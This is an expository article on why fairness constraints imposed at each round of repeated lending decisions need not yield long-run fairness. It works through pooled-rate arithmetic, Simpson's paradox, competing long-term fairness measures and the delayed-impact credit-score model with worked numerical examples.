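# Why fairness constraints imposed at every step can miss long-run fairness when populations change

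## Background: fairness criteria, repeated decisions and changing populations

Algorithmic fairness is the area of machine learning that studies how automated decisions treat different demographic groups and how to make that treatment more equal. Its standard methods use a single snapshot of data and adjust the decision rule until a chosen statistic, such as the approval rate, is the same across groups.

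The usual example in this field is a consumer lender. Every month it scores a new batch of applicants, approves those above a cut-off and waits to see who repays. Many of the same people apply again, and earlier loans and refusals have left some of them better off and some worse. The lender can apply its chosen fairness criterion separately to each month's data, which makes the criterion a per-step constraint. Meeting that constraint every month does not necessarily produce equality over the years.

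### Two criteria

Write $D=1$ for an approval, $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay if approved (a "qualified" applicant), and $G$ for the applicant's group, $a$ or $b$. Demographic parity holds when the lender accepts the same share of people in both groups:

$$\Pr(D=1\mid G=a)=\Pr(D=1\mid G=b).$$

Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay. The share of them who get a loan, known as the true positive rate, must be the same in both groups:

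$$\Pr(D=1\mid Y=1,\,G=a)=\Pr(D=1\mid Y=1,\,G=b).$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the second definition, equal opportunity, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 80 of those in group $a$ would repay but only 50 of those in group $b$. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly the people who would repay. This satisfies equal opportunity, since everyone who would repay gets a loan, but violates demographic parity, since the approval rates are 80% and 50%. To reach parity at 65%, the lender would have to turn away 15 people in group $a$ who would have repaid and lend to 15 in group $b$ who would default. Hardt and colleagues add that a lender can satisfy demographic parity while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval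 rates match.

Equal opportunity avoids both problems but takes the number of qualified people as given. Neither its formula nor that of demographic parity accounts for why group $b$ has only 50 good borrowers, or how many it will have next year. Both criteria are easy to audit because anyone who knows the joint distribution of decisions, outcomes and group membership can check them, but that distribution describes one population at one time.

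### The problem the lender solves each round

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, write out what a lender under a per-step constraint actually does. It gains $u_+$ from each loan to a qualified person, loses $u_-$ on each loan to an unqualified one, and gets nothing from a refusal. Call the payoff from one applicant $R$, and let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the two groups' shares of the population. In each round the lender picks approval rules $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ to solve

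$$\max_{\pi_a,\pi_b}\; p_a\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid G=a]+p_b\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid G=b]$$

subject to equal approval rates, or equal true positive rates, in that round. This is a myopic policy: it maximises the current round's payoff and ignores its effect on later ones. Dropping the constraint gives the profit-maximising policy.

The lender expects to earn $q\,u_+-(1-q)\,u_-$ from an applicant who repays with probability $q$, so without the constraint it approves everyone whose $q$ exceeds $u_-/(u_++u_-)$. If a repaid loan earns $u_+=10$ and a default costs $u_-=90$, this break-even point is 90% for both groups. Under demographic parity, the groups have different cut-offs. Zhang and colleagues show that the repayment probabilities at the two cut-offs, averaged with the groups' population shares as weights, must equal the old break-even point. If the groups are the same size, cut-offs of 85% and 95%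 would satisfy this condition. If the lower-scoring group is only a tenth of the population, cut-offs of 81% for that group and 91% for the other would satisfy it. The smaller group's cut-off can move far from the break-even point because the lender loses little by misjudging a small group.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that cut-offs that differ by group may be open to legal challenge. Some of the criteria, however, generally cannot be met without them. For the long run, the main limitation is that the problem has no term for who will apply next month. Its payoff covers only this month's profit, and its constraint covers only this month's approvals.

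### How the population changes

Some of the change, called induced shift, comes from the decisions themselves. In the lending model of Liu and colleagues, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, so a loan to someone likely to default can leave that person worse off than a refusal would. People whom the lender refuses keep the score they had. This is a simplification, and Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, point out that going without a loan could also cause money troubles. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, present a more recent lending simulator in which repayment adds to the borrower's wealth but default leaves it unchanged. When default doesn't harm the borrower, over-generous lending can hurt only the lender, which removes one of the main ways a fairness constraint can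 backfire.

Decisions can also change how people behave. An approved applicant may use the loan to improve their finances, or may feel less need to stay creditworthy. Zhang and colleagues call these the "leg-up" and "lack of motivation" effects. They model both with transition probabilities, which give the chance that a person will be qualified in the next round, given their current qualification and the decision they received. Each group has its own transition probabilities, which together with the lender's decisions determine how the group's qualification rate (the share of its members who would repay) changes from one round to the next.

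Decisions can also change who takes part. In the model of Palit and colleagues, a group that is repeatedly refused gradually stops applying, which leaves the lender with less and less data from which to learn to treat it fairly. Creager and colleagues describe a related model, by Hashimoto and others, in which people whom a classifier gets wrong tend to leave. As the badly served group shrinks, overall accuracy can rise because the people who lowered the average have left, so a manager tracking only overall accuracy would think the system was improving.

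Other changes, called external drift, have nothing to do with the lender. For example, a recession pushes up defaults everywhere, or a rival closes and its customers start applying. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives macroeconomic trends and changes in who chooses to apply as typical causes. Liu and colleagues restrict their analysis to a single round partly because wider economic conditions might overwhelm the effect of lending over longer periods.

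A lender can limit induced shift by making different decisions, but it can only forecast a recession or adapt to one. The two kinds of change can still look the same in its records. If defaults rise in one group, the lender cannot tell from that alone whether last year's loans or the closure of a local factory caused the rise.

### Modelling the feedback

Performative predictions are predictions that alter what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper's central concept is a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which assigns to each model $\theta$ the population that results from using it. The map covers induced shift but not external drift. In its basic form, it also assumes that a model produces the same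 population whenever an institution deploys it, regardless of which models were used before, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in their review of the field. An institution that keeps retraining on the data its last model produced may reach one kind of equilibrium, in which retraining no longer changes the model. The model is then optimal for the data it produces, but another model might do better on the data that it would itself produce. This definition of equilibrium does not require equality between groups.

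In real lending, past outcomes affect later decisions, since last year's default is still on the borrower's file. A Markov decision process can represent this with states (the applicants' credit scores), actions (approve or refuse), a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward (the lender's profit). Usually a discount factor sets how much later rewards count. If it is zero, the lender is again myopic and considers only immediate profit. Reinforcement learning is the standard way to find a good policy in such a process. The program learns by trial which decisions give the highest reward summed over many steps.

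A model that optimises over the whole period can also include a fairness constraint at every step. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, maximise total reward over the whole period while keeping the gap between groups within a tolerance at each step. Such a policy can steer the population towards states where fairness requires giving up less reward. A lender that solves the myopic problem again each month also faces a constraint in every round, but it does not take into account how its decisions change the population.

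### Outcomes the lender never sees

Lenders learn whether someone repays only if they grant the loan, so the outcomes of refused applicants stay unknown. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Demographic parity can still be measured, because counting approvals requires no outcomes, but equal opportunity compares approval rates among applicants who would repay, and the lender cannot identify all of them. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if a lender measures the equal opportunity gap only among the people it accepted, the result is always zero, because everyone in that sample got a loan and the true positive rate is therefore 100% in each group. The measured gap would be zero even if the lender approved nine in ten good borrowers in one group and one in ten in the other.

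The lender can try to fill in the missing outcomes by predicting whether refused applicants would have repaid. Errors in those predictions then affect the measured gap, and they matter most for the group that the lender refuses most often. Repeated decisions make the problem harder because each round's approvals determine which outcomes the lender can use when it next updates its rule.

### What "long-run fairness" means

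Researchers use the phrase for at least four different things:

- Equal pooled rates. Add up a group's acceptances over all rounds, divide by its eligible people over all rounds, and compare the groups. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, define long-run fairness in this way.
- Equal cumulative benefit. Each group collects the same expected total benefit over the period, whatever the modeller counts as a benefit. One version in the survey by Gohar and colleagues is return parity, which allows the two totals to differ by no more than a set tolerance.
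- Equal scores or wealth at the end. The groups finish with the same average wealth or credit score, or the same qualification rate.
- Equal participation. Neither group drops out of the pool. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, track the ratio of the two groups' sizes as people stay or leave.

A policy can meet one of these and fail another. If a lender approves 60% of applicants in each group every year for ten years, the pooled rates are equal. But if one group began with lower scores and defaults more often, its members may end the decade further behind than they started. And if refused applicants in one group give up while those in the other try again, approval rates can still be equal after most of the first group has left, because the rates count only people who apply.

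In simulations by Palit and colleagues, when a lending policy was trained towards equal true positive rates, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the policy was trained towards equal wealth instead, it served nearly everyone. These results depend on how the simulator decides who applies, but they still show that a definition of long-run fairness must specify which quantity should be equal.

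### How strong a claim the evidence can bear

The defensible claim is only that per-step constraints do not guarantee long-run fairness. Even a stylised model can establish this, because one sound counterexample is enough to disprove a guarantee.

Fairness constraints imposed at every step can help or harm over time, so the stronger claim, sometimes made, that they always do harm is false. In the 2020 paper on qualification, Zhang and colleagues find that the same constraint can promote equality or worsen disparity, depending on how people's qualifications respond to decisions and how group membership relates to the features the lender sees. Liu and colleagues find that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline in a group's average score. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) also cites results in both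 directions in its related-work survey, including an analysis of when affirmative action constraints improve long-run outcomes despite short-term drawbacks.

Under some conditions, fairness can even benefit the lender. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) compare policies that give fairness more or less weight. When fairness means helping the worse-off group, giving it enough weight leaves the lender better off after deployment if lending to disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them in a state where the lender's loss is lower than if it had refused them. They warn that if the loss is a count of the lender's prediction errors, it can fall because applicants become *less* qualified, so a lower loss doesn't prove that borrowers are better off.

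The literature is poorly placed to show how often real institutions end up in the bad case. According to Gohar and colleagues, a typical study models how the population changes in some domain, uses the model to show that a policy is unfair in prolonged use, and then proposes a fairer policy. The same researchers therefore often build the model, identify the failure and propose the fix. They work this way because, as Palit and colleagues note, the standard credit datasets are snapshots taken under one fixed acceptance rule, with no repeated decisions, and an experiment on real applicants would mean deploying rules that the experimenters expect to fail.

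## Arithmetic: why equality at every step need not add up

A lender can approve two groups at the same rate in every round and still approve them at different rates over the whole period, even if no borrower reacts to its decisions. This can happen when the approval rate varies from round to round and the two groups' applications are spread differently over time.

Suppose a lender satisfies equal opportunity in each of two years. In year 1 it approves 50% of the qualified applicants in each group. In year 2 it has more money to lend and approves 80% in each. Each group has 400 qualified applicants over the two years, but most of group $a$'s apply in year 2 and most of group $b$'s in year 1.

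| Qualified applicants approved | Group $a$ | Group $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Both years | 290 of 400 (72.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) |

An auditor who checked either year alone would find no gap, but over the two years, group $b$ gets 60 fewer loans than group $a$ for the same number of qualified applicants.

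### The weighting formula

Let $n_{g,t}$ be the number of eligible people in group $g$ in round $t$. Under equal opportunity these are the qualified applicants, and under demographic parity they are all the applicants. If both groups have the same rate $r_t$ in round $t$, the pooled rate of group $g$ is

$$\bar r_g=\frac{\sum_t n_{g,t}\,r_t}{\sum_t n_{g,t}}=\sum_t w_{g,t}\,r_t,\qquad w_{g,t}=\frac{n_{g,t}}{\sum_s n_{g,s}}.$$

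The weight $w_{g,t}$ is the share of the group's eligible people who arrived in round $t$. Subtracting one pooled rate from the other gives

$$\bar r_a-\bar r_b=\sum_t (w_{a,t}-w_{b,t})\,r_t.$$

The gap is zero if $r_t$ is the same in every round, because each group's weights add up to one. It is also zero if the two groups' weights match. Otherwise, it is zero only if the differences in some rounds happen to cancel those in others. Group size doesn't matter, because the weights are shares. One group can be ten times larger than the other without causing a gap, as long as both groups' applications are spread across the rounds in the same proportions.

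With two rounds, the formula reduces to $(w_{a,2}-w_{b,2})(r_2-r_1)$, which in the lending example is $(0.75-0.25)\times(0.80-0.50)=0.15$. The gap is therefore large only when the common rate changes a lot and the groups differ a lot in timing.

Selection rates change a lot in practice. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found that the agency shortlisted about 18% of candidates in 2017 but only about 9% in 2022, and that the rate fell for both men and women. More applications per vacancy could plausibly explain the drop. Suppose the agency had shortlisted both sexes at exactly 18% in one year and 9% in another, and that 60% of the men's applications but only 40% of the women's came in the better year. The gap over both years combined would be 1.8 percentage points. The actual gap in 2017 alone was about 6.5 points, so the weighting effect would be fairly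 small in a case like this. Equal rates in each round can still produce a combined gap, but its size in any real institution depends on the counts in each round.

Equal opportunity is more vulnerable to this problem than demographic parity. If the same customers apply every month, both groups have the same weights under demographic parity, however their finances change, so parity every month gives parity overall. Under equal opportunity, the weights depend on how many customers would repay, and that number can rise in one group and fall in the other even if the applicants stay the same. The formula holds whether a recession or the lender's own past decisions caused the change.

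### Simpson's paradox

The lending example is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every part of a dataset changes or even reverses when the parts are combined. Srinivasan (2020) made this connection in *ML-fairness-gym*, which presents Google's toolkit for simulating long-run effects. A simulated lender had equal true positive rates at every step but unequal rates in aggregate, and Srinivasan concluded that equal opportunity is hard to interpret while the population is changing.

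*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) describes a well-known case that involves university departments instead of years. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Yet most of the departments compared accepted women at a higher rate than men. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

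Simpson's paradox is a fact about averages and cannot settle whether the pooled rate or the separate rates give the fairer comparison. That depends on why people end up in different parts of the data and on who sets the rate in each part. People usually cite Berkeley as a warning against the pooled figure, since the overall gap did not show that any department favoured men. Berkeley's applicants chose their departments, whereas borrowers have much less choice about the year in which they need money, and the lender decides how strict to be that year. The case for using the pooled rate is therefore stronger in lending, though it is weaker when a shortage of funds leaves the lender no alternative.

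### Three ways to measure bias over time

Xu and colleagues built an extreme version of the lending example, which makes a good test for any measure of long-run bias. In the first round, one blue applicant and 100 red applicants apply to a bank for loans, and the bank refuses them all. In the second round, 100 blue applicants and one red applicant apply, and the bank approves them all. The two groups have equal approval rates in each round, 0% in the first and 100% in the second. But over both rounds combined, the bank approves 100 of 101 blue applicants and only 1 of 101 red applicants.

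In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, Yin, Raab and colleagues square the difference between the groups' acceptance rates in each round and limit the sum of these squares over the whole period. For the blue and red applicants this sum is $(0-0)^2+(1-1)^2=0$, so the measure shows no bias.

Another approach compares the benefit that each group accumulates. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, require the average cumulative benefit to be the same for both groups, where the benefit might be 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed return parity. With $u_t$ for the benefit in round $t$, $\gamma$ for the discount factor and $\varepsilon$ for the tolerance, their condition is

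$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t u_t\;\Big|\;G=a\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t u_t\;\Big|\;G=b\Big]\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

Xu and colleagues calculate this measure for their example, without discounting, as $(0/1-0/100)+(100/100-1/1)=0$. That result depends on using each round's approval rate as the benefit. If the benefit is instead the number of loans, the blue group receives 100 and the red group one, and the bias is obvious. Chi and colleagues do suggest a similar ratio for predictive policing, where the benefit in each period is the number of crimes the police discovered divided by the number predicted.

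Raw counts have a different weakness, since a group with ten times as many applicants should receive more loans. Wen and colleagues address this by averaging over the people who start in each group and following them through time. Their method suits a lender whose customers stay the same, but it is harder to apply when new people arrive every month in changing numbers.

Xu and colleagues propose a third measure, which they call Equal Long-term Benefit Rate. Its ingredients are a group's supply $s_{g,t}$, such as loans to qualified applicants, and its demand $n_{g,t}$, such as the number of qualified applicants. They add up each over time and only then divide:

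$$\text{benefit rate of group } g=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t s_{g,t}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t n_{g,t}\big]}.$$

The bias is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. Without discounting, the benefit rate is the pooled rate (in expectation). With a single round, it reduces to the ordinary static criterion. For the blue and red applicants, the bias is 99/101, or about 98 percentage points.

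Adding up per-round rates has a further problem. Suppose the bank instead approves one of the 100 red applicants in the first round and refuses the single red applicant in the second. The red group still gets one loan.

| Measure | Original example | One red approval moved to round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared per-round gaps | 0 | 1.0001 |
| Difference in summed approval rates | 0 | 0.99 |
| Difference in benefit rates | 99/101 | 99/101 |

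The two measures that add up rates jump from zero to about one, even though the red group is no worse off. Approving one of 100 applicants raises that round's rate by one percentage point, while approving a lone applicant raises it from 0% to 100%. A bank trying to minimise either measure would therefore refuse all 100 red applicants in the first round and save its one approval for the second. Xu and colleagues call this temporal discrimination, because members of the same group count for more or less depending on when they apply.

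Their own measure, like any approval rate, can stay equal while one group's demand shrinks. They acknowledge this and suggest adding a separate term to the lender's objective to prevent it.

### Why sums carry over and ratios do not

If the gap between groups is zero in every round, the gaps also sum to zero. Du, Muthirayan and colleagues (2024) note this in *Long-term Fairness For Real-time Decision Making*, but add that exact equality in every round is often infeasible, so designers usually permit a small gap. Small gaps that all favour the same group add up in proportion to the number of rounds. A gap of two percentage points every month totals 240 points after ten years, although the average is still two.

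Equality in every round guarantees equal sums because each round adds its own term, with the same weight for both groups. The pooled rate cannot be split into rounds this way, because it divides each group's approvals by that group's total demand, which nobody knows until the period ends. Meeting the constraint in March therefore does not guarantee equal pooled rates in December. For the same reason, Xu and colleagues explain, standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning do not apply directly to their measure, since those methods are designed for limits at each step or on a cumulative sum.

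The lender could get round this by fixing a target rate $c$ in advance. Group $g$'s pooled rate equals $c$ exactly when

$$\sum_t\big(s_{g,t}-c\,n_{g,t}\big)=0,$$

which is a sum again. If the lender approves a share $c$ of each group's eligible people in every round, both pooled rates must equal $c$. An ordinary per-step constraint is weaker, because it only requires the groups to match each other and lets their common rate change from round to round.

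With a fixed target, the lender can't lower its approval rate in a recession or raise it in a boom. Wen and colleagues consider an even stricter rule that gives everyone the same chance of a loan regardless of credit score. This rule maintains demographic parity however the population changes, but it ignores everything the lender knows about who will repay. In their loan simulation, it reduced the bank's reward (profit minus a penalty for risk) from 10.43 to 10.00.

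### Equal totals from unequal rounds

Pooled rates can also be equal when the rates in every round are unequal. The two-year lender could close the 15-point gap by making 60 more loans to group $b$, approving 200 of that group's 300 qualified applicants in year 1 and 90 of the 100 in year 2. Both groups would then have 290 approvals out of 400 qualified applicants, a pooled rate of 72.5%. But the lender would have approved 67% of qualified applicants in group $b$ against 50% in group $a$ in year 1, and 90% against 80% in year 2. An auditor checking each year separately would find group $a$ at a disadvantage both times.

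In other cases the advantage switches sides. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, imagine dividing 80,000 vaccine doses between two countries. One plan gives the first country 20,000 doses a month for two months, then gives the second country the same. The other gives each country 10,000 doses a month for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses either way, but under the first plan the second country gets nothing for the first two months, which matters if early vaccination saves lives. COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID vaccines, explicitly aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate.

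### Can a good year make up for a bad one?

Critics of pooling can object that it lets a good year make up for a bad one, even though the two years affect different people. If a lender refuses a qualified applicant in year 1, that applicant gains nothing when the lender approves someone else from the same group in year 2. The long-term constraint of Du and colleagues permits this offsetting because it requires only that the gaps add up to zero over time.

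Offsetting is easier to defend when it benefits the same people who were disadvantaged earlier. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2024) considers two lecturers who have taught 8.5 and 3.5 courses over the past four semesters. If the university now divides the teaching equally every semester, the difference of five courses never shrinks. If it gives the next three courses to the second lecturer, the difference falls to two, and the lecturer who had taught more gets the relief. A lender cannot compensate loan applicants in this way if they apply only once.

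Defenders of pooling can reply that group criteria already average over different people, even within one round. A monthly true positive rate lets a loan to one person on the 30th offset a refusal to another on the 1st. Someone who rejects all offsetting between people would have to give up group criteria and judge each decision individually. People who accept group criteria mainly disagree about how long a period to average over.

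Very short periods don't work well for measuring or enforcing fairness. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of a company that has interviewed three candidates from each of two groups and hired one from the first and two from the second. The hiring rates are one third and two thirds, but six decisions are too few to reveal a pattern. The same difference after 1,000 candidates would be good evidence of bias. Du and colleagues also note that all of one group's applicants in a short round may happen to be unqualified, and strict demographic parity is then especially harmful.

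Measuring fairness over a long period can hide a long spell of poor treatment, and a fixed end date lets a system be fair up to that date and biased afterwards. Alamdari and colleagues propose checking fairness at regular intervals as well as at the end, with the option of judging the whole process by its worst checkpoint. A lender that did this could not offset a bad year with a good one, but it would have to trade yearly equality against pooled equality. In the two-year example, letting group $b$'s approval rate exceed group $a$'s by 10 points each year would cut the pooled gap from 15 points to 5, and closing the gap this way would take a 15-point difference every year.

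Torres and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to older decisions, arguing that people care more about recent events. If the lecturers in their teaching example have equal loads from now on, the weighted score reaches 99% of perfect fairness after 2, 5 or 26 semesters, depending on how fast the weights decline. It does so even though the first lecturer has still taught five more courses than the second.

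## Theory with one round of feedback

The arithmetic above works even if borrowers never react to the lender's decisions. When loans also change people's credit scores, a fairness constraint can lower the average score of the group its designers wanted to protect in a single round of lending. Liu and colleagues proved this in 2018 with the lending model described earlier.

### The outcome curve

Let $f_g(x)$ be the share of group $g$ with credit score $x$, and $q(x)$ the chance that a person with that score repays. This chance rises with the score and, once the score is known, does not depend on the group. Repayment adds $c_+$ points to a borrower's score and default removes $c_-$ points, so an approved person can expect a change of

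$$\Delta(x)=c_+\,q(x)-c_-\,\big(1-q(x)\big).$$

Refused applicants keep their score. If the lender approves a share $\pi_g(x)$ of the people at each score, the group's mean score changes by

$$\Delta\mu_g=\sum_x f_g(x)\,\pi_g(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. People whose chance is between 67% and 80% would gain from loans that lose the lender money, and *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* calls them "investment candidates".

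A lender that approves people from the highest score downwards lends first to those most likely to repay, so each further loan raises the group's mean score by less and eventually lowers it. Liu and colleagues call the graph of $\Delta\mu_g$ against the share of the group approved the outcome curve. It rises, peaks and then falls. They say a policy causes relative improvement if the group's mean score ends up higher than under the profit-maximising policy, and relative harm if it ends up lower. A policy causes active harm if the mean score falls below where it started.

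### A worked example

This example applies the figures above to 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to the protected group. Profit is in units of what one repaid loan earns.

| Chance of repaying | Share of protected group | Share of other group | Expected score change if approved | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 60% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20% | none | +7.5 | −0.5 |
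| 50% | 70% | 40% | −37.5 | −1.5 |

Approving the best 10% of the protected group raises its mean by 5.25 points. Approving the next 20% as well brings the gain to its maximum of 6.75. Each further 10% reduces the gain by 3.75 points, so it falls back to 5.25 when the lender approves 34% of the group and to zero at 48%.

The profit-maximising lender approves only the top bracket, which is 10% of the protected group and 60% of the other. Demographic parity requires it to approve both groups at the same rate. Above 30%, each extra percentage point adds one loan in the protected group, which loses 1.5, and nine in the other group, which together earn 4.5. The lender therefore raises the rate to 60% for both groups. In the protected group, loans to the upper two brackets add 5.25 and 1.5 points, while loans to the bottom bracket remove 11.25, for a net change of −4.5.

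Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve even more of the protected group. In the other group, 74 people in every 100 would repay, and 54 of those 74 are in the top bracket, so approving only that bracket gives a true positive rate of 73%. In the protected group, 58 in every 100 would repay, but 35 of those 58 are in the bottom bracket, so the lender has to approve about 69% of the whole group to reach the same rate.

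| Policy | Protected group approved | Repaid and defaulted loans per 100 members | Change in protected group's mean | Lender's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising | 10% | 9 and 1 | +5.25 | 275 |
| Demographic parity | 60% | 38 and 22 | −4.5 | 220 |
| Equal opportunity | 69% | 42 and 26 | −7.7 | 207 |

The other group's mean rises by 31.5 points under all three policies, so the gap between the groups' means widens by about 26 points under profit maximisation, 36 under demographic parity and 39 under equal opportunity. Both constraints equalise a rate in this round but leave the groups further apart in credit score.

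The result depends heavily on the size of the protected group. If it made up 30% of the population, an extra percentage point above a 30% approval rate would mean three loans that lose 4.5 in total and seven that earn only 3.5. The lender would stop at 30%, the peak of the protected group's curve, and the group would gain 6.75 points. Equal opportunity would also stop the lender there. Under demographic parity the gap would widen by only 9 points, mostly because the lender would cut the other group's approval rate from 60% to 30%.

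### What holds in general

Liu and colleagues prove versions of these results for arbitrary score distributions. If profit maximisation approves a smaller share of the protected group than of the other group, and that share is below the point where the curve starts to fall, demographic parity causes relative improvement for some range of group sizes. If approving the protected group at the other group's profit-maximising rate would lower its mean score, demographic parity causes active harm whenever the protected group is small enough. Equal opportunity has similar conditions, with true positive rates in place of approval rates. Replacing the strict constraint with a penalty on the gap only moves the lender's policy to some point between the profit-maximising policy and the fully constrained one.

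Equal opportunity can also fail in the opposite direction, by making the lender approve fewer people in the protected group. Suppose 30% of the protected group have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 10% chance, while half of the other group have a 90% chance and half have a 70% chance. The profit-maximising lender approves 30% of the protected group and 50% of the other, which gives true positive rates of 79% for the protected group and 56% for the other. If the protected group is 10% of the population, the most profitable way to equalise these rates is to cut its approvals from 30% to about 21%. Demographic parity never lowers approvals for a group that profit maximisation approves at the lower rate.

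Neither criterion is better in every case. When the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but the protected group's is shifted down, and the chance of repayment rises linearly with score, equal opportunity lends to fewer members of the protected group than demographic parity does. Under a mild further condition, there are group sizes for which equal opportunity raises the protected group's mean score while demographic parity lowers it. In the worked example, the distributions differ in shape, and equal opportunity does more damage.

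The profit-maximising policy cannot lower a group's mean score as long as every loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's expected score. The lender approves only people it expects to profit from, so under this assumption each approval raises the group's expected mean. Liu and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that a lender loses the whole loan in a default but earns only interest on a repayment. Good collateral could make this assumption fail. If a default cost the lender in the worked example only half of what a repaid loan earned, its break-even point would drop to 33%. It would then approve the entire protected group, whose mean would fall by 19.5 points even without a fairness constraint.

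### The test on credit scores

To test whether realistic groups could fall in the harmful range, Liu and colleagues used 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, on a scale of 300 to 850. They compared Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers, setting their population shares at 18% and 82%. They counted a borrower as defaulting if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. They took repayment probabilities from the data separately for each race and assumed the same 75-point gain and 150-point loss as in the worked example.

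When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the mean score of the Black group. Equal opportunity gave that group about the same result as profit maximisation, and neither caused active harm. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the lender needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even, and no policy led to enough lending to cause active harm.

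The score distributions and repayment rates are real, but the score changes and the lender's costs are assumed. Nobody observed how scores changed after a bank lent under demographic parity. The test therefore shows that groups with realistic scores can end up in the harmful range, but it doesn't establish that they do, especially since raising the assumed cost of a default from four to ten removes the harm.

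### How much rests on the assumptions

The most questionable assumption is that refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. In the worked example the profit-maximising lender refuses 90% of the protected group, so a loss of just six points per refusal would lower the group's mean score under that policy too. At about 20 points per refusal, demographic parity would do as well as profit maximisation. At 50 points the ranking reverses completely, with the mean falling by about 40 points under profit maximisation, 24.5 under demographic parity and 23 under equal opportunity.

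Liu and colleagues reply that a refused application lowers a real credit score only slightly compared with a default. They also show that their results still hold when refusal lowers the score, provided that profit maximisation still doesn't lower the protected group's mean. In the worked example, that condition fails when a refusal lowers the score by six points. Creager and colleagues raise the related objection that the model records no lost opportunity when the lender refuses someone qualified. The original paper's answer is that this loss appears as a growing gap between the groups. It does, but the outcome labels don't reflect it. Profit maximisation in the example refuses 49 of the 58 people in the protected group who would have repaid, and the outcome still counts as an improvement because the mean rises.

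A mean also hides who gains and who loses. Under demographic parity, 38 members of the protected group gain 75 points and 22 lose 150. The average falls, although more people gain than lose. Whether this counts as harm depends on how much worse a ruined credit record is than a missed loan, which an average score does not measure. Liu and colleagues name individual outcomes as a subject for future work.

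The analysis stops after one round because the designer of such a system usually knows when it will be evaluated and redesigned. But the first round is weak evidence of where a group will eventually end up. The 38 people who repaid will apply again with better scores and the 22 who defaulted with worse ones, so models with many rounds can reach different conclusions.

The lender also has to know how likely people are to repay. Suppose it believes that people in the protected group's bottom bracket have a 50% chance of repaying, when the true chance is 70%. It would make the same decisions as before, but demographic parity would now raise the group's mean by 9 points, against 5.25 under profit maximisation. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a lender that underestimates a group's scores lends it too little, both with no constraint and under demographic parity. For equal opportunity,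 they need an extra condition on the errors. Underestimation therefore makes a constraint less likely to cause harm and more likely to help.

Overestimation should have the opposite effect, but the proof doesn't cover it. Because of selective labels, a real lender may struggle to tell whether it is overestimating or underestimating.

### Fair in training, unfair in use

In the model of Liu and colleagues, the protected group can end up worse off even when the lender satisfies the fairness criterion. The criterion can also stop holding once decisions depend on the predictions. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) prove in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* that this can happen even if the population stays the same, including how each person would respond to a loan.

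Their argument starts from the fact that a loan may change the outcome that the classifier predicts. Let $p_t$ be a person's chance of getting a loan at time $t$, and let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the chances of a good outcome without and with it. The overall chance of a good outcome is

$$(1-p_t)\,m_0+p_t\,m_1.$$

When loan officers begin to use the classifier, $p_t$ changes, and so do the outcomes. Any criterion that compares predictions with outcomes, such as equal opportunity, can then fail. The predictions do not change, so if the classifier gave both groups the same share of positive predictions in training, it still does. Demographic parity then still holds for the predictions, but it may not hold for the loans, because loan officers decide how to use the predictions.

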